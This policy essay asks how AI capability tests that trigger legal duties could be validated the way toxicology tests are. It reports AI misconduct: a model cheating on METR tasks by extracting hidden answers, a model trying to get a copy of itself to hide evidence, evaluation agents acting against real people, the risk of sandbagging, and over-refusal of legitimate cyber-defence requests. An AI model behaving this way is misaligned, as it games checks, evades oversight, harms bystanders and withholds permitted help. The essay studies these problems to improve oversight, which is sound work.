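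At the next stage, test scores help determine whether a model needs outside evaluation under the Code, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the Act. A company following the Code doesn't need outside evaluators to test a new model for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on suitable benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and the company must have no other reason to expect more risk. If the new model's scores are mistakenly low, the company can skip the check most likely to reveal the error.

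In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of trigger. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and not to cross them until they have better ways to monitor AI behaviour. He acknowledges that developers measure perplexity on different datasets, and that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Like acidity as a test for skin irritation, perplexity could therefore be reliable without being relevant enough.

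### What the EU's Code asks of an evaluation

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) found that no standards existed for the quality of evaluations of general-purpose AI. They proposed that evaluations aim for internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The Code, published in July 2025, requires the first three.

Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible under the test conditions. A company might show this by using enough tasks, keeping the tasks out of the model's training data and repeating the test under different conditions. External validity means the results are a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

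These aims overlap heavily with reliability and relevance. The main difference is that the Code sets standards for how a company evaluates one model, while Guidance Document 34 sets standards for the test itself. The Code's appendix on evaluations doesn't require anyone to try a test first on models of known capability, and it sets no target for agreement between evaluators. A company can also support a claim of reproducibility with a peer review instead of having outsiders repeat the evaluation.

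Its practical requirements are more specific. Evaluators should usually have at least 20 working days and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. They also need the budget to find software bugs and refusals that would lower a score. Companies must normally bring in qualified outside evaluators, but they can proceed without them if an early search finds none. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers more detailed advice, collecting practices from statistics, psychology, biology and other fields.

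### Matching the requirements to AI

Most of the requirements for a toxicity test have a rough counterpart in AI. The pairings below are an analogy, not an agreed standard.

| Toxicity test | AI trigger test | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Prompts, tools, computing budget and scoring software | Someone may later find a better way to use the same model |
| Prediction model | Rule that places a score above or below a threshold | Evaluators often rely on judgement across several results |
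| Laboratories | Independent evaluators | The developer usually controls access to the model |
| Reference chemicals | Models of known capability | Few exist near the most serious thresholds |
| Coded samples | Tasks the model has not seen before | Tasks leak into training data, and a model may recognise a test |
| Applicability domain | Types of model and ways of using them | The next model may be more capable than any in the study |
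| Animal or human data | Evidence of real-world harm | Severe cases are rare |

The protocol is harder to standardize for AI than for chemicals. A technician who follows the EPISKIN instructions doesn't have to find a way to make an irritant damage the tissue. An AI model's score, however, depends on how well the evaluator writes the prompts, which tools the model has and how long it can work. A low score may therefore mean only that the evaluator did not find the best way to use the model.

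The Code deals with this by requiring evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could. This is sensible but conflicts with a fixed protocol, because two evaluators doing their best will choose different tools and get different scores. As a compromise, every evaluator could run the same fixed test and then try to improve on the result by any method. Organisers could put the fixed part through a ring trial. The free part would help catch false negatives, although its results would be hard to compare.

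The applicability domain is also a problem, because a trigger test often has to assess a model more capable than any before it, and good results on older models don't show that the test will work on the new one. This is less of a problem for skin tests, because a validation study can include chemicals from harmless to severely corrosive, and a new chemical will usually fall within that range.

### How the testing software changes a score

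Although ARC-AGI-3 isn't a trigger test, Astra's results on it show how much a protocol can matter. The benchmark is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its organisers ran Astra with two versions of the software that connects the model to the games.

The standard version lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other version, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six settings for how much the model reasons.

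| Reasoning setting | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law set a threshold of 50%, Astra would exceed it at every setting with the adapter, but at only three of the six with the standard software. An evaluator also couldn't safely assume that more reasoning always raises the score, because with the standard software Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little.

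OpenAI had already found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official software threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

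OpenAI looked into this because the low score seemed wrong for a model that had done well elsewhere. On a trigger test, a low score would spare the company an obligation, so it would have less reason to investigate, and outside evaluators would have to look for the fault.

A ring trial should catch this sort of disagreement quickly. If three evaluators received only the games and a short description of the test, they would probably build different software and get very different scores, which would show the organisers that the protocol was too loose. Without that warning, people compare scores produced with different software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the standard software.

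ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels. The standard software gives a fairer comparison between companies, and the adapter is closer to how customers use the model. For a trigger test, the choice between them should depend on the test's stated purpose. A rule about what customers could do with a product needs a test with at least the tools those customers will have.

### How cheating changes a score

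Evaluators can also disagree about how to score the same attempts. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

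METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the first figure. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust.

Fixing the scoring rule in advance would make evaluators agree, but they still wouldn't know which score was right, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to complete it honestly. EPISKIN's protocol corrects for chemicals that interfere with its dye. METR had no comparable correction for cheating, and dropping the attempts in which the model cheated left it without data for several of the longest tasks. A reasonable rule would be to treat a model that cheats this often as outside the test's applicability domain and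 report no score.

METR still had to reach a view on OpenAI's thresholds. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be correct, but it was an expert judgement that another evaluator couldn't reproduce by following a protocol.

The evaluation was also less independent than a good ring trial. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under Guidance Document 34, reviewers should see the full data.

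### Faulty tasks

More evaluators won't help if the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, and a model passes each one if its solution passes hidden software tests. Three experts reviewed every problem before it was included. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

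The most common fault was a hidden test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test, for instance, required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a programmer who solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. A perfect skin test would likewise lose points when judged against an imperfect rabbit test.

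Other errors raised scores. All the models OpenAI checked could reproduce a known solution or exact details of some problems, which suggests that their training data included those problems. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions.

OpenAI recommended replacing the old benchmark with a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI says results like these inform its decisions under the Preparedness Framework.

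The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some hidden tests were too lenient, so incomplete solutions could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

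A ring trial would have missed most of these faults. Three evaluators who ran the same 731 tasks with the same scoring software would have agreed closely, because they would all have used the same broken tests. People had to read individual tasks and solutions to find the faults. Even then, engineers reviewed only the 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so the other 445 could still contain faults.

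Opening the tasks to review makes such faults easier to find. But publishing a benchmark lets the answers get into training data, whereas publishing a chemical's test results doesn't change how the chemical behaves. An independent body could keep the tasks private and let reviewers inspect them in confidence. Fewer people would then look for mistakes, so the body would have to pay for a thorough review.

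### Joint tests by government institutes

The closest AI counterpart to a ring trial is a series of joint tests by government AI institutes. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led before the network's opening meeting in San Francisco. They tested one model as a "proof-of-concept" to start working out good practice for international testing.

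The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Comparing languages is a useful check on whether a test transfers, because a translated prompt may be easier or harder than the original, and people scoring the answers may apply the rules differently.

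The third exercise tested AI agents, which can plan and use tools. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the same three leaders. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, ran the cybersecurity tests with two other members.

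UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says the third exercise aimed to align the participants' approaches to testing agents. The exercise was closer to prevalidation than to a full ring trial, because the institutes were still working out what the protocol should be. But they have already dealt with some of the practical difficulties of joint testing, and they don't sell the models they test.

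In a full ring trial, three institutes might classify 12 models as above or below a threshold without seeing one another's results. Unlike living skin, software can be copied exactly, so the organisers would have to decide how much of it the institutes should share. If they all run the same code, their agreement shows little about whether the written protocol is clear, so at least one institute should build the test from the protocol.

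Some disagreement would remain even with identical code, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a threshold of 50%, and a model has a 52% chance of solving each task. It would reach the threshold in about seven runs out of ten. If three institutes each ran the test once, all three would reach the same classification only about 36% of the time. To reduce this disagreement, they would need more tasks, repeated runs or a borderline category like the one in the OECD's skin-allergy guideline.

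### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently because of it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. The main problem METR reported was cheating, which can raise scores, and the model's awareness is not evidence that it lowered its scores on purpose.

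Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is still a serious possibility for a trigger test. OpenAI lists it among the risks it is developing tests for, and the Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk of it. Repeating the test elsewhere would give little protection, because if a model hid an ability from every evaluator, their results would agree but be wrong.

This also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR found it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks evaluators can't tell whether such a model is safer from ordinary tests before release,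 because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Evaluators could measure part of the problem by training 20 capable models to hide a particular ability, mixing them with 20 models that lack it, and counting how many of the first group a test catches. This would give the test's sensitivity to sandbagging, but the figure would probably be too high, because concealment that researchers train on purpose may be cruder than any that develops during normal training. Similarly, a skin corrosion test looks more sensitive than it is if it is validated mainly on strong acids, which are easy to detect.

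### Too few cases of severe harm

To check a test, toxicologists can find dozens of chemicals that irritate rabbits and at least a few with good human data. AI trigger tests often concern events such as a major cyberattack or a biological attack, which nobody can ethically cause to check a test. Real incidents provide a little evidence. Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows what one model could do in one setting, but not which other models could have done it.

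Harmless models are just as hard to identify. If nobody has used a model in a serious attack, the model may lack the capability, its safeguards may be working, or nobody may have tried. Good safeguards also prevent the incidents that would provide reference data.

Tests are easier to validate in cybersecurity than in most areas because, as with the duckweed test, evaluators can measure something close to the outcome of concern. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. One route to the Critical level requires a model to find and exploit flaws without human help, so it matters how much the researchers contributed.

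OpenAI has rated both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. If a new test flagged both, its measured sensitivity would be 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 100%. The real uncertainty would be greater than this interval shows, because both models come from one company and their ratings depend partly on other tests.

Tests for help with biological weapons are further from the real event. Evaluators can ask a model questions, or compare how well people do safer tasks with and without its help. Experts can explain why success on these tasks should indicate danger, as toxicologists do when they link cell damage to a rash, but they can't calculate how often the test would be wrong about a real attack. The Code tells companies to leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as how accurate similar assessments have been, but for biological weapons companies have almost no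 record from which to judge that accuracy.

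## What a validation delay would cost for AI trigger tests

AI models improve so quickly that a trigger test may stop being informative before anyone has finished validating it. By contrast, a chemical's toxicity stays the same, so a test guideline that took a decade to agree on can still be useful for decades.

### How long AI tests stay useful

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. No legal duty depends on it, but its history is unusually well documented. It launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By September 2026, about 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% and called the test saturated.

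The problem set was faulty for most of that time. In January 2026 Epoch AI found mistakes affecting two of the problems, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected set, released on 12 June, after 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems had been corrected and 7 removed. If correct answers to those 19 problems would always have been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%, and a trigger set at 70% could never have gone off.

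A one-year ring trial that began at the launch would have left about two months of validated use, and most of that year would have gone to studying the faulty version. The corrected version lasted about 12 weeks. A three-year process would still have been running almost two years after the test stopped being useful for comparing the best models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had a similar experience with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model couldn't complete a second range, Cooling Tower, but a newer version of it had by May (AISI's *How fast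 is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

AISI then built Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no deliberate way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, had succeeded in every run they completed (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI said "it was solved the first time we used it" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Zero Energy did separate these models from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time. But a regulator who wanted to validate the test first would have had no time to do so before the leading models passed it.

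These could be unusually bad cases. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning that the five best models scored too much alike to tell apart. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated. The figures depend on the method, since comparing the best three models instead of five moved more than half of the benchmarks into a different saturation band. Keeping the tasks private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question.

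Some tests are further from saturation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges in FrontierCyber, a test of finding flaws in real systems, but none of the Elite ones. A wide range of difficulty should keep a test useful for longer, provided the levels match what models find difficult. Astra solved more of the Hard challenges (39%) than the Medium ones (30%), so FrontierCyber's levels may not.

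### Estimating a test's useful life

AISI's work allows a rough estimate of how long a test will last. Like METR, it estimates models' time horizons, but for cyber tasks and an 80% success rate. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the best model's is now *h*, and the hardest task in the test has length *H*, then the test has roughly this many months left:

$$L \approx d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

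The longest task in AISI's main set takes an expert 12 hours. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 8 months. At that rate, if the best model can do one-hour tasks, models would reach 12-hour tasks in about 29 months. In February 2026, AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would shorten this to 17 months. Two newer models then exceeded both trends, and one of them completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

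At 4.7 months per doubling, a test needs tasks about six times as long to last through an extra year of validation. For an extra three years, the tasks would have to be about 200 times as long. The hardest task would then take an expert more than a year of full-time work, and someone would have to write it and check the answer.

However, a trigger test can remain useful after the best models pass it, because regulators also have to classify the other models. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, three months after another model became the first to complete it. Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the leading models (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Moonshot planned to make the model open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. AISI estimates that a leading open-weight model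 trails the most advanced models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A test validated three months too late for the leading companies might therefore still be in time for open-weight models. That would be useful, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### A simple model of the delay

The following model is only illustrative. Suppose a test is useful for *L* months and validation takes *V* months, with *V* less than *L*. The harm per month is *c* with no trigger, *e*₀ with an unvalidated trigger and *e*₁ with a validated one. Harm includes damage from dangerous AI models that the test misses and the cost of unnecessary precautions on harmless ones.

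Regulators could wait for validation before using the test, or use it while the study is running:

$$\text{Waiting} = cV + e_1(L-V)$$

$$\text{Using it meanwhile} = e_0V + e_1(L-V)$$

The last term is the same in both, so the difference is (*c* − *e*₀)*V*. Waiting is better only if an unvalidated trigger does more harm than having no trigger. The test's quality after validation doesn't affect this choice.

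Suppose dangerous models would cause €10 million of harm a month with no trigger. An unvalidated trigger reduces this harm to €3 million, but its false alarms cost another €3 million, so the monthly total, *e*₀, is €6 million. Validation improves the test enough to lower that total to €3 million. If the test is useful for 14 months and validation takes 12, waiting for validation costs 10 × 12 + 3 × 2 = €126 million. Using the unvalidated test during validation costs 6 × 12 + 3 × 2 = €78 million, which is €48 million less.

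If false alarms cost €10 million a month instead of €3 million, *e*₀ rises to €13 million. Using the test while it is being validated then costs €162 million, which is €36 million more than waiting. An unvalidated trigger can also do harm through false reassurance, for example if a company drops other precautions because its model passed.

Regulators need a rough idea of *e*₀ to make the choice, but it depends on the error rates that validation is supposed to measure. A small prevalidation study would help, and without one they have to guess. If they thought there was a three-in-four chance that *e*₀ was €6 million and a one-in-four chance that it was €13 million, the average would be €7.75 million. That is still less than €10 million, so they should use the test, and they could withdraw it if early results from the validation study were bad.

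Whether to validate at all also depends on the study's cost, *K*. Without validation, regulators would choose the less harmful of using the unvalidated test and having no trigger. Validation therefore pays if:

$$K < \left(\min(c, e_0) - e_1\right)(L-V)$$

In the first example, the right-hand side is 3 × 2, so a 12-month study is worth paying for only if it costs less than €6 million. A three-month study would be worth up to €33 million, because it would leave 11 months of validated use. A study that takes longer than the test lasts is worth nothing for that test, although it may teach the organisers something about the next one.

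The model holds monthly harm constant, but the harm from a missed AI model probably grows as AI models improve. It also treats a test's lifespan as unaffected by use. Akhtar and colleagues think repeated optimisation against a fixed benchmark makes the top scores converge, so a trigger that companies had a strong reason to avoid might stop being useful sooner than an ordinary benchmark.

### Nothing to fall back on

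A toxicologist who used this model would usually give *c* a much lower value. While EPISKIN was being validated, regulators still accepted the rabbit test, so chemicals were still checked for irritation. Because of the delay, labs used more animals and spent more money, and people kept relying on a test that was sometimes wrong.

An old test already in force can reverse the answer. Suppose it keeps the monthly harm to €4 million and the other numbers are unchanged. Waiting 12 months for the new test then costs 4 × 12 + 3 × 2 = €54 million, while using the unvalidated test in place of the old one still costs €78 million, so it is better to wait. Toxicologists can therefore defend a slow process by pointing to the test already in use, which AI regulators often can't do.

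AI regulators already have some alternatives to a validated test, however. The EU's compute threshold applies without any test of the model, and experts can judge a model from several kinds of evidence, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also have safeguards that don't depend on a particular score. These lower *c* and make waiting more reasonable, but nobody has measured how well any of them identifies dangerous models. An agency that wants to wait for a validated test should explain which of them will protect people in the meantime.

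### How quickly an AI test could go through validation

The runs themselves should be fast, because the organisers don't have to ship chemicals or living tissue and can run many copies of a model at once. AISI and its American counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, one week after the model's release. It was a preliminary assessment of one model, not a validation study, but it shows two governments can test the same model without months of preparation.

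Repeating a run is also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A trial in which three institutes each ran 12 models ten times would need 360 runs, which at those prices would cost roughly $60,000 to $154,000 in computing. That excludes salaries and the five months it took to build the range. Corrections can be quick too. Epoch AI released its repaired problems a month after announcing the errors.

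The rest of the process may not be so fast. In toxicology, the ring trial usually took only a small part of the time between a proposal and a guideline. Even if AI researchers could finish the equivalent of a ring trial in a week, validation would still take years if the other steps took as long as they did in toxicology.

Some obstacles are particular to AI. Three institutes can't compare results unless they all have access to the same version of a model. Two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but only one could complete Cooling Tower, so institutes that tested different versions might blame the test for a difference between the models. Secrecy also limits who can check the tasks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI doesn't share the other 20.

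Tests of dangerous capabilities also need secure environments. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). A ring trial that depended on those evaluations would have stopped too.

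Disputes over relevance are likely to take longest, because further runs would show how consistently a model beats Zero Energy but not how many real networks it could break into. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, though it thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks.

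It therefore seems possible to validate a test in three to six months if the organisers agree on access and on the test's purpose before they start. If they try to settle those questions after the results are in, validation would probably take more than a year.

### Validation before legal force

The most cautious option for lawmakers is to give a test no legal force until someone has validated it. Developers would then know the test's error rates before it could delay a product, and they would find it harder to challenge the result in court. Waiting for validation makes most sense when a false alarm would be very expensive, as with a ban on releasing a model, or when other protections are already strong.

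The main drawback of a validation delay is the period without protection, which regulated companies would have a reason to prolong. They control access to the models that the validation organisers need to study, so a company could postpone its own obligations by cooperating slowly. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to provide access. Even then, a test like Zero Energy would take effect after the leading models had passed it.

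### Provisional triggers with an expiry date

A provisional trigger takes effect immediately and lapses on a fixed date unless a study supports it. In the model, it is worth using whenever an unvalidated trigger is better than none, and regulators can make that more likely by attaching a lighter duty to the trigger. In the example with expensive false alarms, *e*₀ was €13 million. If the trigger required an extra outside evaluation instead of a delayed release, and this change halved both the harm prevented and the cost of false alarms, *e*₀ would be €11.5 million, still worse than no trigger. If the lighter duty halved the cost of false alarms but prevented just as much harm, *e*₀ would fall to €8 million and the trigger would be worth using. The duty therefore has to be cheap for harmless AI models but still prevent harm from dangerous ones.

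One objection is that provisional rules tend to become permanent, much as regulators relied on the rabbit eye test for decades without formally validating it. An expiry date would force someone to look at the evidence, but if the validation study ran late, the regulator would probably extend the trigger rather than leave a gap. If the date could not be extended, a company with a model close to the threshold could wait for the trigger to lapse.

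Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to set rules for revising or retiring a benchmark when they design it. Retiring a test that triggers a duty shouldn't automatically end the duty. If every leading model passes a test of dangerous ability, the test no longer distinguishes between them, but all of them may now need the safeguards. The regulator should keep the duty for models above the old threshold while it looks for a harder test.

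### Validating the procedure

Organisers could instead validate a procedure for writing, checking, running and scoring tasks, then replace the tasks regularly. This approach borrows from modular validation and performance standards in toxicology, which avoid repeating a whole study after every change. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend regular updates and rotating sets of hidden tasks.

The saving could be large. Suppose that validating the procedure takes a year, but each later set of tasks needs only a one-month check and lasts 14 months. Each of those sets would have 13 months of validated use instead of two. With the original numbers, and provisional use during the check, the harm over each set's life would be 6 × 1 + 3 × 13 = €45 million instead of €78 million.

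The weak point is that the new tasks may not be equivalent to the old ones. If the new set is harder, a model needs more capability to reach a 50% threshold. Organisers can check for this by running the same models on both sets. AISI made a comparison of this kind when it tested seven models on an existing range and a new one over 122 runs (AISI). But organisers can't fully check a set that is meant to be harder than any before it if the models they run fail it.

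Even experienced designers made serious mistakes with Zero Energy. AISI built it with a security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security architecture. AISI intended the models to break into the outer computers before they could reach protected parts of the network, but a mistake in the router's settings let them skip that step. The designers also badly misjudged how long the range would last. A good procedure should reduce such mistakes, but someone would still have to examine each new set.

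### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

OpenAI has treated some models as High risk without proof that they had reached that level. It also strengthened its precautions for GPT-6 Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for firm evidence, Astra would have had weaker precautions for the few weeks until the company confirmed the rating.

One correct guess doesn't show how often such guesses are wrong. While models are improving quickly, a company that classifies a model too early may look right soon afterwards because its next model crosses the threshold. That limits the damage from a false alarm, since the precautions would soon have been necessary anyway, but it makes false alarms harder to count.

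These precautions still have drawbacks, many of them for people who use AI for defence. A security engineer checking her own company's network may ask a model the same questions as an attacker. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure doesn't measure how many legitimate requests Astra also refuses. If defenders can't get help while attackers find a less restricted model, the precautions could make networks less safe.

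OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. This reduces the harm from a false alarm while keeping the safeguards for everyone else. It works less well for a small charity or local council that has no security team to apply for access.

A larger problem is that poor tests make "cannot rule out" easier to satisfy. If the tests were bad enough, a company could never rule out any danger, and every new model would get the strictest classification. A regulator could exempt a developer from the precautions if a validated test showed that its model was below the threshold. Developers would then have a reason to help pay for validation and finish it quickly, whereas they benefit from delay if the rule takes effect only after validation. The regulator would have to choose the test, though, because developers would otherwise fund whichever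 one was easiest to pass.
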